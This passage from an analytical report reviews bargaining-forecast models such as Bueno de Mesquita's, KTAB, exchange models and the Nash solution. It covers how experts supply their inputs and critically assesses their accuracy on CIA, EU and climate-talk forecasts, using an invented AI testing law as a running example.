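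Each simulated turn has four phases. Actors first estimate one another's tolerance for risk, starting from their own and adjusting halfway towards the other's. Each then picks the rival it would gain most from pressing and works out a deal that both would prefer to a fight, in which both sides can move. An actor that receives several proposals adopts one by a weighted random draw. No actor seeks risk, so a case like Luxembourg's in the car-emissions reconstruction, where risk-seeking helped a tiny country beat the UK, cannot arise in the same way.

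The experts gave President Xi Jinping an influence of 100 on the rules for private firms but a salience of only 30. Premier Li Keqiang scored 65 on both and therefore had more weight. After ten turns, the actors had gathered around Xi's starting position of 30, which meant allowing private participation only as an exception and with government approval. The United States government moved from 100 to 20 in the first turn. On CNPC, the simulation predicted limited reform, between 20 and 40, although the experts had generally expected substantial change.

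The study then moved Xi's starting position from one end of the scale to the other over eleven runs, and did the same for Li on the first issue. On the rules for private firms, the outcome barely changed. The study treats this as a sign of institutional inertia, but the result depends much on the scores. Xi held 30 of the 400 units of weight, or 7.5 per cent, and moving that share rarely shifts a median far. The simulation takes his share as given, so it doesn't test whether he could decide the question alone. His starting position was also the weighted median before the first turn, so the ten turns added little to that forecast.

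Wise and colleagues say that researchers have tested models of this kind on centuries of European wars, every vote in the US Congress and several thousand policy analyses. Those tests support the broad idea that influence and distance shape decisions. But they used other programs, so they provide little evidence about design choices specific to KTAB, such as the halfway adjustment or the random draw.

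### Trading support across issues

Every version described so far treats bargaining as a contest in which actors give way under pressure, but Stokman and Van Oosten's 1994 exchange model treats it as a trade. *Modeling Conflict And Exchange In Collective Decision Making* contrasts the expected-utility model, which resolves conflicts, with the exchange model, which regards politics as similar to economic exchange.

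Suppose a bill has two open points: a testing period of 0 to 100 days and a maximum fine of 0 to 100 million euros. Three actors have equal influence. The developers want 0 on both, the consumer coalition wants 100 on both, and the ministry wants 50 on both. The developers have a salience of 80 on testing and 20 on fines, the coalition has 20 on testing and 80 on fines, and the ministry has 50 on each. The weighted means are 30 days and 70 million euros.

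The developers and the coalition can both do better by trading support. If the coalition supports 0 days and the developers in return support a fine of 100 million, the weighted means become 17 days and 83 million. Each side gives up 13 points on the issue it cares less about and gains 13 on the other. Both outcomes move farther from the ministry's positions. An exchange model searches for such trades between actors on opposite sides, starting with the one that benefits the pair most. Because each pair ignores the harm its trade does to others, a long series of trades can leave even the traders worse off than if nobody had traded.

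Exchange models need at least two issues that the same actors are deciding at about the same time. They also assume that actors keep their promises, which is more plausible among governments that meet every month than between a company and a regulator that may never negotiate again. In *Collective Decision-Making Models Applied to Labor Negotiations in the Netherlands*, Rojer (1999) ran an exchange model and the expected-utility model on the same three variables: preferred outcomes, salience and potential power. An analyst who has scores for several linked issues can therefore run both models and see whether their forecasts differ.

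### What happens if nobody agrees

The Nash bargaining solution, named after the mathematician John Nash, does not simulate any moves. It starts from the reversion point, which is what happens if the talks fail, and finds the outcome that maximises the product of everyone's gains over it. Because the gains are multiplied, an outcome that gives any actor nothing scores zero. The usual way to add salience is as an exponent:

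score of an outcome = product over all actors of (value of the outcome − value of the reversion point)^salience

In the testing-law example, suppose failure means no law, which amounts to 0 days. The developers want 10 days, so they would rather have no law than anything above 20. Between 10 and 20 days, the developers' gain shrinks as the period gets longer, while the ministry's and the coalition's gains increase. If value falls in proportion to the distance from each actor's preferred period, and the saliences are 50, 30 and 100, the score peaks at about 14 days.

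The forecast changes if every actor would much rather have any law on the scale than no law. If actors' losses also rise with the square of the distance from their preferred positions, the product peaks close to the average position weighted by salience, which is 58 days. The solution therefore behaves much like a weighted mean when having no law would be very bad for every actor, and otherwise like a veto. The 58 days exceed the ordinary weighted mean of 36 days because this version leaves out influence, including the developers' score of 90.

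Schneider, Finke and Bailer (2010), in *Bargaining Power in the European Union*, compared several such models on 66 legislative decisions and found that a version with salience predicted best. They assumed that all actors had the same reversion point. In their *Webappendix*, they warn that some actors may expect losses when positions lie on both sides of that point, because any move away from it hurts someone. They therefore assume that EU actors value efficient decision making highly.

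Failed negotiations can hurt some actors much more than others. Finke and Bailer's *Crisis Bargaining in the European Union* applied three established bargaining models to the reforms that followed the euro crisis. It found that market pressure mattered most at the height of the crisis and that it weakened the debtor countries. To capture this, an expert must estimate both what failure would look like and how bad it would be for each actor.

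The table sets out what each approach adds to the original model and what it needs beyond position, influence and salience on one issue.

| Approach | Feature of real bargaining | Extra input or choice |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 model | Threats and uncertainty about rivals' toughness | A resolve score for each actor |
| KTAB, one issue | Chance in which side wins | How satisfaction falls with distance; how actors use their influence |
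| KTAB, several issues | Different priorities within one package | A position and a salience for each actor on each issue |
| Exchange models | Trading support | The same scores on at least two linked issues |
| Nash solution with salience | The consequences of failing to agree | The reversion point and its value to each actor; influence is optional |

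## How are the inputs obtained from experts?

Every version of the model needs numerical inputs from experts, usually collected in interviews. Scholz and colleagues found no account in the open literature of how Bueno de Mesquita collects them. Anyone repeating his work has to derive the questions from his definitions of the inputs or borrow from other researchers, especially those who study the European Union.

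### The interview

The interviewer first chooses one decision and its issue scale. A number of testing days works better than "How strict will the AI law be?", because two experts can mean different things by "strict". The ends of the scale should be the most extreme outcomes that any actor seriously argues for. A longer scale is a problem in the 2011 model because it widens the range of proposals an actor considers. On the 90-day scale, the ministry with a resolve of 40 considered only proposals less than 36 days away. On a 365-day scale, it would consider proposals up to 146 days away, though nothing about the ministry has changed.

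When a decision has no natural unit, the interviewer and the expert should write down what several points on the scale mean before they place any actor on it. Otherwise one expert can place a government at 30 and another can place it at 50 when both have the same policy in mind.

The interviewer then builds the list of actors by asking who is trying to change the outcome, who could block it, and who would step in if it moved. An organisation whose parts argue for different outcomes needs several entries. If an economics ministry wants 10 days and a digital ministry wants 60, a single entry for "the government" at 35 matches neither ministry's position.

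The expert then scores each actor in answer to questions like these:

| Input | Question |
|---|---|
| Position | What outcome does this actor argue for when it talks to the others? |
| Influence | If everyone tried as hard as they could, how far could this actor sway the rest, given that the strongest scores 100? |
| Salience | When this issue comes up on a busy day, how much other work will the actor put aside for it? |
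| Resolve | How bad a deal would this actor accept to get an agreement, from 0 (no compromise at all) to 100 (any deal)? |

The program counts only rounds of talks, so to put a date on the forecast, the interviewer must also ask the experts how long a round is likely to take, as Bueno de Mesquita does.

### Where the answers go wrong

Experts easily confuse an actor's position with what it privately wants. The 2011 model can take either, although Bueno de Mesquita concedes that true wishes are hard to know. Mixing the two is worse than using either one throughout. An expert who knows the developers well may report what they secretly want, then report what the consumer groups say in public because she knows nothing else about them. The developers would then look further from a deal than they are.

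Formal power is an imperfect substitute for influence, though a tempting one because anyone can look it up. The influence scores in the car-emissions data appear to be based on it. Germany, France, Italy and the UK each score 0.16, Luxembourg scores 0.03, and all ten scores match the countries' shares of the 63 votes in the Council of Ministers when the European Community had ten members. Vote shares are a reasonable guide when a dispute ends in a vote, but they give Germany, with its large car industry, the same influence over car emissions as Italy. They would also give no influence to a carmaker or, in an AI case, to an adviser whom the minister trusts.

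Another mistake is to count a lack of effort twice. The ministry in the testing-law example already has a low salience, but an expert who thinks it "isn't really pushing on this" might also cut its influence from 100 to 30. Its weight would then fall from 30 to 9, the developers would hold more than half of the total weight, and the weighted median would drop from 30 days to 10.

Salience is also easy to mistake for strength of opinion. A think tank may believe passionately in an extreme position, such as a 90-day testing period, but its salience is low if its only employee covering this law also covers five others.

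The name "resolve" can mislead experts, because a high score means a willingness to settle. An expert who takes it to mean stubbornness will give a stubborn negotiator 90 when the correct input is 10. In his 2010 article, Bueno de Mesquita called the same variable "flexibility", which is the better word to use in an interview.

### Are the experts supplying facts?

In a 2010 reply to criticism from Tetlock, Bueno de Mesquita defends the division of labour between expert and model with an example from the Cold War. Liberal and conservative analysts agreed that both superpowers were amassing nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but their politics shaped how they interpreted these facts. Liberals feared an uncontrolled arms race and predicted that arms-control treaties would prevent disaster, although there was little evidence that treaties made war less likely. Conservatives predicted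 that better weapons and firm alliances would keep the peace, and tended to overlook the evidence on how deadly wars were when they did occur.

Feder's experience at the CIA gives the argument some practical support. He found that asking analysts for the model's inputs made it easier to avoid both assuming that the future will look like the past and ignoring alternative outcomes. He also reported that the model's forecasts were more precise than those of the analysts who supplied its inputs. Both drew on the same analysts' knowledge, so the gain must have come from how the questions divided up the problem, the bargaining theory, or both.

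However, some of the inputs are judgements or forecasts rather than facts. An actor's position comes closest to a fact, because actors usually have to tell others what they want. Influence is a judgement about an all-out contest that nobody has observed. Resolve is partly a forecast of how readily an actor will yield, and much of the model's purpose is to work out who yields. The Cold War analysts would probably have disagreed about these scores too. A conservative might have put the Soviet leaders' resolve near 0 and a liberal at 50, so having the model make the final forecast would have removed only some of the effect of their politics.

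Looking up the inputs without asking an expert is one way to test whether they are facts. Bueno de Mesquita did this for about 100 countries when he used the 2011 model to forecast how democratic each would become after 1980. He took each country's position from Polity, a database that rates how democratic governments are, and its influence from the size of its economy. He estimated salience from the risk that the leader would lose office, and derived resolve from his own theory of how governments change.

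He called the data "rather crude", and some of the weights look implausible. The United States has an influence of 213.63 but a salience of only 34.17, so its weight is 73.0. Japan's weight is almost the same, at 72.1, because its salience is 99.9. Italy's weight of 35.7 is higher than the Soviet Union's 29.3, though few specialists on the world of 1980 would have accepted that Italy mattered more to the spread of democracy. An expert could have corrected these scores, but only by using the kind of judgement that the division of labour is meant to avoid.

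### How researchers collected the European Union data

Most systematic tests of these models rely on scores that researchers gathered from people close to EU lawmaking. Thomson, Boerefijn and Stokman (2004) describe a data set of expert judgements on 174 issues from 70 European Commission proposals. It covers the preferences of the Commission, the European Parliament and the 15 member states at the time, which makes up to 2,958 positions, not counting salience scores. The researchers interviewed officials who had followed the proposals and asked them to place the actors on a scale from 0 to 100, with the most extreme positions at the ends.

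The tests based influence on voting rules. Bueno de Mesquita explains that every member state counted equally when a decision had to be unanimous. For other decisions, the researchers used the Shapley–Shubik index, which measures how often a member's vote would turn a losing coalition into a winning one. He objects that the index treats all coalitions as equally plausible, whatever their members want. The models generally fitted the outcomes better when he gave every actor the same influence in all cases. Experts had scored resolve on only nine issues, all from a separate data set, so he set it to 50 for every actor on the 162 issues in his main test.

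The EU tests therefore offer evidence about forecasts that use experts' scores for position and salience, but almost none about whether experts can score influence. This matters for AI because outside a legislature there is often no voting rule to calculate influence from.

The scores are also coarse. Bueno de Mesquita noticed that 75 per cent of the 162 recorded outcomes were multiples of ten, although only 11 of the 101 whole numbers from 0 to 100 are. Some of this is to be expected, since a yes-or-no issue can only end at 0 or 100. But he suspects the coders used a crude scale for both the outcomes and the actors' preferences. If an expert rounds to the nearest ten, the recorded outcome can be up to 5 points away from the real one, so a difference of 2 or 3 points between two models' errors may mean little.

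He adds that such errors affect all the tested models equally, which is doubtful. The weighted median is always some actor's position, so when positions and outcomes are both round numbers, it can match the recorded outcome exactly. A weighted mean or a simulated compromise will usually fall between round numbers. Rounding could therefore make the median look more accurate than it is.

Degner and Leuffen (2016) describe a different approach for a later data set on EU policy, in which the researchers first coded positions and salience from documents, then used expert interviews to check the scores and fill the gaps. The interviewer can then compare the expert's memory with the coded scores. This should help most when the interview takes place after the decision, because an expert who knows the result may remember the losers as less determined than they were.

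### When several experts disagree

Another check is to ask several experts the same questions. *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Expert Interviews* uses the Condorcet jury theorem, a result about majority votes, to link agreement to accuracy. If three experts each have a 70 per cent chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent, the majority is right 78 per cent of the time. Adding more such experts would raise the figure further. But the majority does worse than a single expert if each expert is wrong more often than right, and adding experts helps little if they share a source of error.

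The study applied this reasoning to interviews from the research project Domestic Structures and European Integration. With some exceptions, agreement between the experts was acceptable, and leaving out the leading expert changed it little. Agreement was higher on salient issues, which is mildly encouraging for well-publicised disputes over AI, although experts may agree about a prominent issue simply because they read the same newspapers.

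The IDEA protocol is a procedure for questioning a group. The name stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Suppose five experts are scoring the ministry's influence over the testing law:

1. Each expert investigates alone and gives a lowest plausible score, a highest plausible score and a best guess.
2. The group sees everyone's answers and discusses why they differ, without having to reach a consensus.
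3. Each expert makes a new estimate in private.
4. The organiser aggregates the final estimates, usually by averaging them.

Discussion among the experts is especially useful for these models because it can reveal that one expert scored a ministry's legal powers while the others scored its real influence.

*Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* (Wintle, Smith and colleagues, 2023) tested the protocol on 25 research claims from the social and behavioural sciences. Five groups of five people estimated the probability that each claim would hold up if other researchers repeated the study. They classified 84 per cent of the claims correctly, and participants who considered a wider range of reasons were more accurate. All five groups followed the protocol, so the study cannot show how much worse an ordinary meeting would have done. Repeating a study also eventually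 shows who was right, but experts who score influence get no such feedback, because nobody ever learns whether the ministry's true influence was 85.

Averaging the experts' final estimates can discard useful information. Suppose one expert says the ministry is arguing for 30 days, while another has heard that it now wants 80. The average is 55, a position neither expert believes the ministry holds. Because the ministry's position is the weighted median in this example, 55 would also be the forecast. It is better to run the model once with each expert's scores and report both 30 and 80, so that the analyst knows to check the ministry's current position.

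The model can also take ranges as inputs. Bueno de Mesquita often runs it many times with slightly different inputs and reports an interval that contains 95 per cent of the results. Drawing each input separately treats the errors as unrelated, but an expert who overrates one company will probably overrate the others. It is therefore safer to keep each expert's scores together and vary them within that expert's ranges. The interval will still be too narrow if the experts are overconfident.

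### Finding experts on AI decisions

Much of the information about a public dispute over an AI law is available in documents, such as the replies that companies, trade associations and campaigners publish to government consultations. A company's reply is good evidence of its position. An analyst could code these documents first and then ask experts to fill the gaps, as Degner and Leuffen describe. Some of Bueno de Mesquita's forecasts in his 2009 book used inputs that students had found on the internet.

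Public statements are much weaker evidence of resolve. A company that threatens to leave the market if testing lasts longer than 30 days is already bargaining and wants the ministry to believe that its resolve is 0. Bueno de Mesquita recognises that such a threat may be a bluff, and the program can raise the score in later rounds if holding out harms the company too much. But the program still starts from the wrong score if the expert took a bluff at face value. The interviewer should ask what the company did after its earlier threats. Companies also say different things to different audiences. If a company praises testing in speeches but asks the ministry for the shortest possible period, the table should record the position it took with the ministry.

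When a lab decides whether to hold back a model, perhaps a dozen people know who argued for what. Most of them work for the lab, and confidentiality agreements may bind those who have left. Journalists and outside researchers often depend on the same few insiders. Five outside experts could therefore agree because they all heard one person's account, and the jury theorem, which assumes independent judgments, would give no reason to trust them.

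The insiders' own interests may also bias their answers. Employees may own shares in the company. A safety researcher who has just lost an argument may score her team's influence too low, while a manager who wants to reassure outsiders may score it too high. If the forecast will reach a ministry, an industry expert has a reason to describe every company as unwilling to change its position. EU officials have loyalties too, but an interviewer in Brussels can ask one delegation about another. The nearest equivalent in a lab is to have people from different departments score every department, including their own, then compare each person's score for their own department with the scores others give it.

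The discussion step of the IDEA protocol would also need to change, because employees of rival labs cannot talk freely about unreleased models. An interviewer could interview them separately and share their ranges anonymously, but the experts then could not question each other's reasons.

The 2011 model assumes that every actor knows everyone's position, influence, salience and resolve, which would not match AI actors even if the experts' scores were perfect. The assumption is roughly true of governments that negotiate with one another every month, but a regulator may not know that a lab is considering a delay.

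## How accurate have these models been on political decisions?

Accounts of the original model often say that it is right about 90 per cent of the time. The figure comes from Feder, who compared the model's forecasts with events while he was at the CIA and wrote up the evaluation for *Studies in Intelligence*, the agency's internal journal. Outsiders could read it only after the agency had declassified it and a 1995 anthology had reprinted it, according to the notes to *The Future as Arbiter of Theoretical Controversies*. The details below follow the summary in a 2011 article by Bueno de Mesquita, the model's author, rather than Feder's own account. The article puts the number of cases at more than 1,700, although Bueno de Mesquita has given more than 1,200 elsewhere.

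### What counted as a hit

Feder called a correct forecast a bull's eye if it was exactly right and on target if it was in the neighbourhood of the outcome. The 90 per cent includes both. If the AI testing law ended up at 30 days, a forecast of 35 would presumably be on target, but a forecast of 50 would count only if the neighbourhood was large. Bueno de Mesquita admits that the meaning of the 90 per cent figure is "not as clear as I would like", because most of the evaluators did not explain how they measured accuracy.

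Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher at Victoria University of Wellington, pointed out in 2002 that the analysts who supplied the model's inputs were also right about 90 per cent of the time by Feder's count, which suggests that a forecast could be fairly imprecise and still count as right. Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, also describes looking for evidence that game theory can predict real conflicts. He wrote to 474 e-mail addresses that he had collected to recruit game theorists for his own experiments, in which role play forecast better than the game theorists did. He received 18 responses, several of them automatic, and none offered substantive evidence of predictive accuracy.

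Bueno de Mesquita replied that Green had left out the more important half of Feder's result. The model hit the bull's eye about 60 per cent of the time, and the analysts half as often. He added that when the model and the analysts disagreed, the model was right.

That last claim must be narrower than it sounds, because Feder gives a score of about 90 per cent for both the model and the analysts. If the two had disagreed about the general outcome in 10 per cent of cases and the model had been right in all of them, its score would have been ten points higher than the analysts'. Either such disagreements were rare, or the claim refers to disagreements about detail.

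The gap between 60 and 30 per cent is large, but it is much stronger evidence for the model if Feder asked the analysts to answer on the same scale as the model. It is unclear from Bueno de Mesquita's summary whether he did. The model always gives a point on a scale, while an analyst may have written that France would take a limited part in the missile-defence programme, which could hardly count as exactly right. If Feder compared such sentences with the model's numbers, the model had an advantage unrelated to its theory of bargaining.

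Other researchers cannot match the forecasts to their outcomes, because the CIA has declassified that analysts asked certain questions but not the years in which they asked them. Bueno de Mesquita calls Feder one of the model's "independent auditors". Feder did not build the model, but he had used it for years and spoke in its favor.

### Were the questions hard?

In a 2009 review of Bueno de Mesquita's book *The Predictioneer's Game*, Tetlock argued that a 90 per cent hit rate means little without a benchmark. A forecaster who says every day that it will not rain in Phoenix will have an excellent hit rate. A forecaster who always predicts war will catch every war, but will also raise many false alarms.

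Bueno de Mesquita answered with a list of 18 questions drawn from Feder and from Ray and Russett. They include whether the Italian government could be brought down over wage indexing, when Brazil would hold its presidential election and whether the 1991 coup in the Soviet Union would succeed. Informed people disagreed about these questions at the time, so the comparison with Phoenix does not fit them. But 18 is a small sample of more than 1,700, and people who thought well of the model chose them. Several of the questions also have only two possible answers, so random guessing would get about half of those right.

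Tetlock's other challenge, which was harder to answer, was that the model might be doing no more than averaging does. He called the record impressive and praised Bueno de Mesquita for tracking his forecasts' accuracy, which few social scientists do. But he doubted that beating individual experts was much of an achievement, because the average of several people's forecasts usually beats them too. Bueno de Mesquita agreed that this was the telling objection. The CIA figures he quotes don't settle it, because they compare the model with the analysts and not with a plain average of the positions the analysts supplied.

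### Forecasts published in advance

Some of the model's forecasts are public. Bueno de Mesquita counts hundreds in peer-reviewed books and journals that were accepted or printed before the outcome was known. One concerned the two Koreas and the United Nations. Ray and Russett note that the journal printed the article after the UN had voted, but its editor stated on the first page that it was submitted and accepted before the vote. They also cite an assessment of the Soviet coup that Decision Insights dated 19 August 1991, the day the coup began.

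Publishing a forecast in advance shows that nobody adjusted the model after seeing the outcome. But nobody seems to have collected all of these forecasts and scored them by one rule, which would be needed to calculate a success rate. Authors also choose which forecasts to submit, and later lists are more likely to include a surprising forecast that came true than a dull one that failed.

A few of these publications compare the model with a rival theory. In 2001, for example, Bueno de Mesquita, Rose McDermott and Emily Cope tested it against prospect theory, a psychological account of how people choose under risk, on the Northern Ireland peace process. Bueno de Mesquita says his model generally did better, even though most of these articles had a prominent supporter of the rival approach as a co-author. Including such a co-author is a sensible safeguard, but a handful of cases cannot show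 how often the model does better.

The 2011 model has a shorter public record. Bueno de Mesquita submitted the manuscript of *The Predictioneer's Game* in late summer 2008, and in it he forecast that the Copenhagen climate summit would fail. He says most commentators then expected otherwise, and the summit did fail in December 2009. He also forecast how Pakistan would pursue the Taliban and al-Qaeda, depending on how many troops the United States committed. In an epilogue dated February 2010, he judged those forecasts quite accurate. He invited readers to make their own assessments, but the only one he could report was his own.

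### Against the rule that nothing changes

Tetlock had also suggested that a forecasting model should beat a mindless rule, such as predicting that nothing will change. Bueno de Mesquita applied this test to his forecasts of how democratic about 100 countries would become after 1980, which used rough inputs he had compiled without experts. The 2011 model received no information from after 1980, and each round of bargaining represented one year. The no-change rule repeated each country's 1980 score every year. The table gives the mean errors of the model and the rule, in points on a democracy scale from 0 to 100.

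| Years forecast | 2011 model | "No change since 1980" |
|---|---|---|
| 1981–1990 | 16 | 8 |
| 1991–2000 | 20 | 26 |
| 2001–2008 | 19 | 29 |

For the first ten years, the mindless rule was twice as accurate as the model. After that the model did better, because its errors hardly grew while the rule's more than tripled. Bueno de Mesquita says the model did worse in the early years because it predicted the changes of 1989 to 1991 sooner than they happened.

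A less flattering explanation is that countries that were already democracies in 1980 held well over half of the total weight in his data, so the simulated bargaining would tend to pull the others towards democracy. From 1989, countries did move that way. A rule that moved every country a little closer to the democracies each year would also have done better after 1989, but he did not include one for comparison. His scores for resolve also came from a theory that he and Alastair Smith published in 2009, when they knew how regimes had changed since 1980.

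The improvement also came from a minority of countries. In the 1990s, the median error was 15 points for the model and 10 for the rule. The rule was still closer for a typical country but missed badly on those that had been transformed. The model may therefore suit a forecaster who wants early warning of upheaval, but probably not one who wants to know what a ministry will decide next year.

### 162 European decisions

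The European Union offers a better test because the researchers had experts' scores for the actors and a recorded outcome for every issue. The first comparison, in a 1994 book that Bueno de Mesquita edited with the sociologist Frans Stokman, favoured his model. The alternatives did better in a larger comparison published in 2006 in *The European Union Decides*, edited by Robert Thomson, Stokman, Christopher Achen and Thomas König.

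Each model in such a contest receives the same information on an issue and forecasts an outcome between 0 and 100. The error is the distance in points between the forecast and the actual outcome. The table shows the results for all 162 issues, as Bueno de Mesquita reported them in 2011 when he added his new model to the contest. For his two models and the weighted mean, the table uses the figures he obtained by giving every actor the same influence.

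| Forecast | Mean error | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30.2 | 20.5 |
| Weighted median of the opening positions | 28.2 | 20.0 |
| 2011 model, with every resolve score at 50 | 22.8 | 12.7 |
| Weighted mean of the opening positions | 22.5 | 14.4 |
| Nash solution with salience | 19.5 | not reported |

Someone who knew nothing about the issues and answered 50 on every one would miss by 25 points on average if the outcomes were spread evenly along the scale, and by more if many of them fell at the ends, as they do on yes-or-no issues. The original model's mean error of 30.2 is therefore not clearly better than that.

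The original model was also less accurate than the weighted median it starts from. The simulated bargaining that had helped in the car-emissions dispute raised the mean error by two points across these 162 issues and left the median error almost unchanged.

Every approach had a mean error much larger than its median error. The weighted mean had a median error of 14.4 points but a mean error of 22.5, because some of its misses were very large. On the invented testing law, where the scale runs to 90 days and the weighted mean is 36, those errors are about 13 and 20 days. From a forecast with that accuracy, a developer can conclude that a 90-day testing period is unlikely, but cannot tell whether the period will be 30 days or 45.

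### Achen's conclusion

Achen, a political scientist, evaluated the models in the 2006 book and found that the weighted mean of the opening positions was at least as accurate as any of the more complex models, including those that simulate pressure, trades of support or the EU's formal procedures. He reasoned that a simulation's extra assumptions are not justified if a spreadsheet can match its accuracy.

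Averaging may work well here for two reasons. Experts' mistakes about single actors partly cancel out in an average, whereas a simulation can magnify a mistake when a wrongly scored actor pushes others off their positions. EU governments also prefer broad agreement, and an average of what they all want is a fair guess at what they would agree on.

Bueno de Mesquita accepts part of the point but notes that the weighted mean also depends on theory, because the choice to ask experts about position, influence and salience came from the theory behind the complex models. This argument helps justify the interview questions, but not the rounds of simulated bargaining that follow, which are what distinguish his models from a weighted mean.

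Replacing equal influence with scores based on the EU's voting rules did not help much either. When he did this, the weighted mean's error rose from 22.5 to 23.7, the 2011 model's rose from 22.8 to 25.8, and the original model's barely changed. The most accurate version of the weighted mean therefore weights actors only by salience.

The most accurate entry, the Nash solution with salience, comes from Schneider and colleagues, whose 66 legislative decisions contain the same 162 issues. Like the weighted mean, it has no rounds of bargaining, so neither of the two best approaches by mean error simulates any moves. Bueno de Mesquita compared it with his own 2011 model under four combinations of legislative procedure and voting rule. The Nash solution had the lowest mean error in all four, from 14.5 to 21.6 points, against 16.3 to 26.8 for his model. He objects that Schneider and colleagues did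 not publish median errors or the spread of their errors. Without those figures, it is impossible to tell whether his model was closer on a typical issue. It may have been, since its median error on the full set was the lowest in the table.

### Is the European Union too cooperative?

Bueno de Mesquita's main reply to Achen is that the EU is the wrong place to test his models. He does not expect them to do well where the same parties meet constantly and trade votes.

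To test this reply, he looked for EU issues that were more like the disputes he had in mind. He picked out the 37 of the 162 issues that had no reversion point, meaning no existing EU policy that would stay in force if talks failed, because he reasoned that governments had to bargain harder over them. He also picked out the 111 issues that the researchers had classified as new and not as amendments to earlier laws. The two groups share 29 issues. The table gives mean errors for the weighted mean and for the 2011 model, again with every resolve score at 50.

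| Issues | Influence scores | 2011 model | Weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 without a reversion point | Equal | 16.9 | 19.4 |
| 37 without a reversion point | Voting rules | 19.7 | 19.7 |
| 111 new issues | Equal | 23.4 | 23.8 |
| 111 new issues | Voting rules | 28.0 | 24.7 |
| All 162 | Equal | 22.8 | 22.5 |
| All 162 | Voting rules | 25.8 | 23.7 |

The pattern he predicted appears when every actor has equal influence. The 2011 model is then 2.5 points better than the average on the 37 issues, slightly better on the 111 and slightly worse on the full set. With influence scores from the voting rules, it has no lead on the 37 issues and is more than three points worse than the average on the 111.

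He prefers equal influence because he thinks EU governments cooperate so closely that they treat one another as equals. But he chose the 37 issues because he expected them to be the less cooperative ones, where governments exert leverage. If he is right about that, a government's strength ought to matter more on those issues than elsewhere, and ignoring it ought to make the forecasts worse.

It is also uncertain whether the lack of an existing policy makes negotiators less cooperative. The same governments took part and knew they would meet again, whatever they were negotiating. Issues without an existing policy may differ from the rest in other ways, for example because governments have less fixed views on subjects new to the EU.

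Limiting the test to the 37 issues that should suit the original model best barely lowered its mean error, from 30.2 points on the full set to 29.4, compared with 19.4 for the weighted mean. Its median error halved to 10.0, but the weighted median of the opening positions had a median error of 5.0, so the simulation again made the forecast less accurate than its starting point.

Bueno de Mesquita did not have the Nash solution's forecasts for individual issues, so he could not score it on the 37 or the 111. The tests that favour his model therefore leave out the Nash solution, which did better than his model on the full set.

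He also ran a stepwise regression, which considers several forecasts together and keeps only those that help to explain the outcomes. On the full set it kept only the weighted mean. On the 111 new issues it kept only the 2011 model, and on the 37 issues it kept the 2011 model and the original one, though the original fell just short of the usual level of statistical significance. When two forecasts are nearly the same, stepwise regression tends to keep the slightly better one and drop the other, so its results make the differences in error look larger than they are.

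The 2011 model gave the same forecast as the weighted mean on 63 of the 162 issues, so simulating proposals, threats and revised beliefs made no difference to the forecast on those issues. To make the test harder, Bueno de Mesquita repeated the regressions on the other 99. The results were much the same as before, with the 2011 model ahead on the subsets and the weighted mean ahead on the full set.

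### The nine issues with resolve scores

Bueno de Mesquita's best results come from the nine separate EU issues on which experts had scored resolve, so the 2011 model had all its inputs.

| Forecast on the nine issues (equal influence) | Mean error | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 model, with the experts' resolve scores | 8.9 | 7.7 |
| Weighted mean of the opening positions | 11.8 | 12.5 |
| Original model | 21.5 | 18.5 |
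| 2011 model, with every resolve score at 50 | 22.2 | 16.0 |
| Weighted median of the opening positions | 29.4 | 20.0 |

The 2011 model comes first, with an error of 8.9 points, which is small for this field. On the testing law, an error of that size would be eight days. Bueno de Mesquita concludes that the model substantially outperforms the alternatives when it has complete data.

Nine issues are too few to support that conclusion. The 2011 model's errors on them total about 80 points and the weighted mean's about 106, so a single issue on which the weighted mean did 26 points worse could account for the entire difference. These issues were also easier than most, since the weighted mean's error on them was about half its error on the 162 issues.

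Replacing the experts' resolve scores with 50 more than doubled the model's error. Bueno de Mesquita takes this as a sign of how much the missing scores must have reduced his accuracy on the 162 issues. Resolve may well be valuable information, since a negotiator who will not move can keep a deal far from the average position.

The timing of the scores could explain the result equally well. He does not say whether the experts scored resolve before or after the decisions. An expert who already knows that a government gave way will tend to score it as willing to compromise, so the input would contain part of the outcome being predicted. Scores collected before the decisions would rule this out, but no such data set seems to exist for the EU.

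Giving every government a resolve score of 50 is also a poor way to represent ignorance. The program then assumes that each government would consider any proposal less than half the scale away, which is false for a government that refuses to move at all. So 22.2 is the model's error with a wrong input. It is still the relevant figure for an analyst who has no resolve scores and must enter something. On these nine issues, that analyst would have done far better with the plain average.

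The published results also seem inconsistent. With the experts' resolve scores, switching from equal influence to influence based on voting rules changes none of the results for the nine issues, even in the last decimal place. With resolve set to 50, the same switch lowers the 2011 model's median error from 16.0 to 10.1. The simplest explanation for the first result is that the two sets of influence scores were identical for these issues, but identical scores should not produce the second result, so one of the two comparisons probably contains a mistake.

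Bueno de Mesquita also ran all of these tests of his 2011 model himself, and the outcomes of the 162 issues had been published by 2006. He thanks Thomson and Stokman for comments on earlier versions of the model, and he had compared the accuracy of versions with and without uncertainty about rivals, although he does not say on which cases. This does not imply that he tuned the model to the EU data, but a researcher who can try several versions against known outcomes will tend to keep the ones that happen to fit, even without meaning to.

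In his favour, he published the comparisons in which his models did worse and used data that other people had collected. He called the tests preliminary and asked for more of them, under more varied conditions, before anyone judged which model works best in which setting.

### Tests since 2011

One later study, *Predicting Paris* (Sprinz, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, 2016), met several of these requests. It used the 2011 model, an exchange model and a survey of experts to forecast the results of the UN climate conference of December 2015. After the failure in Copenhagen, nobody could be sure that the conference would produce an agreement. The forecasts were public before the delegates met, and Pashley reported on the project beforehand in *'Predictioneers' forecast Paris climate talks outcome with game theory*. After the conference, the researchers coded the agreed texts and scored the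 three methods against them.

Sprinz and colleagues found that a collective forecast combining the experts' predictions was significantly more accurate than the individual experts' predictions. Tetlock had pointed to this effect of averaging. The difference in accuracy between the two simulations was not statistically significant.

The Paris study is better evidence than the 2011 tests because its forecasts were made before the outcome was known. Its team also included the inventors of both simulations, Bueno de Mesquita for the 2011 model and Stokman for the exchange model, so neither could quietly favour his own. The study covers only one conference, however, so its forecasts on different issues may have succeeded or failed together. The people who coded the final texts also had to turn diplomatic language into positions on a scale, which left room for judgement where a clause was ambiguous.

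The study was also not independent, because the 2011 model's author helped write it. No independent researchers appear to have tested that model on new decisions and published its errors, and a search for such tests from 2020 to 2026 found none. The closest later work uses other models. Finke and Bailer's study of the euro-crisis reforms found that an agenda-setting model, in which one actor makes a proposal and the others compare it with the status quo, explained the outcomes best.

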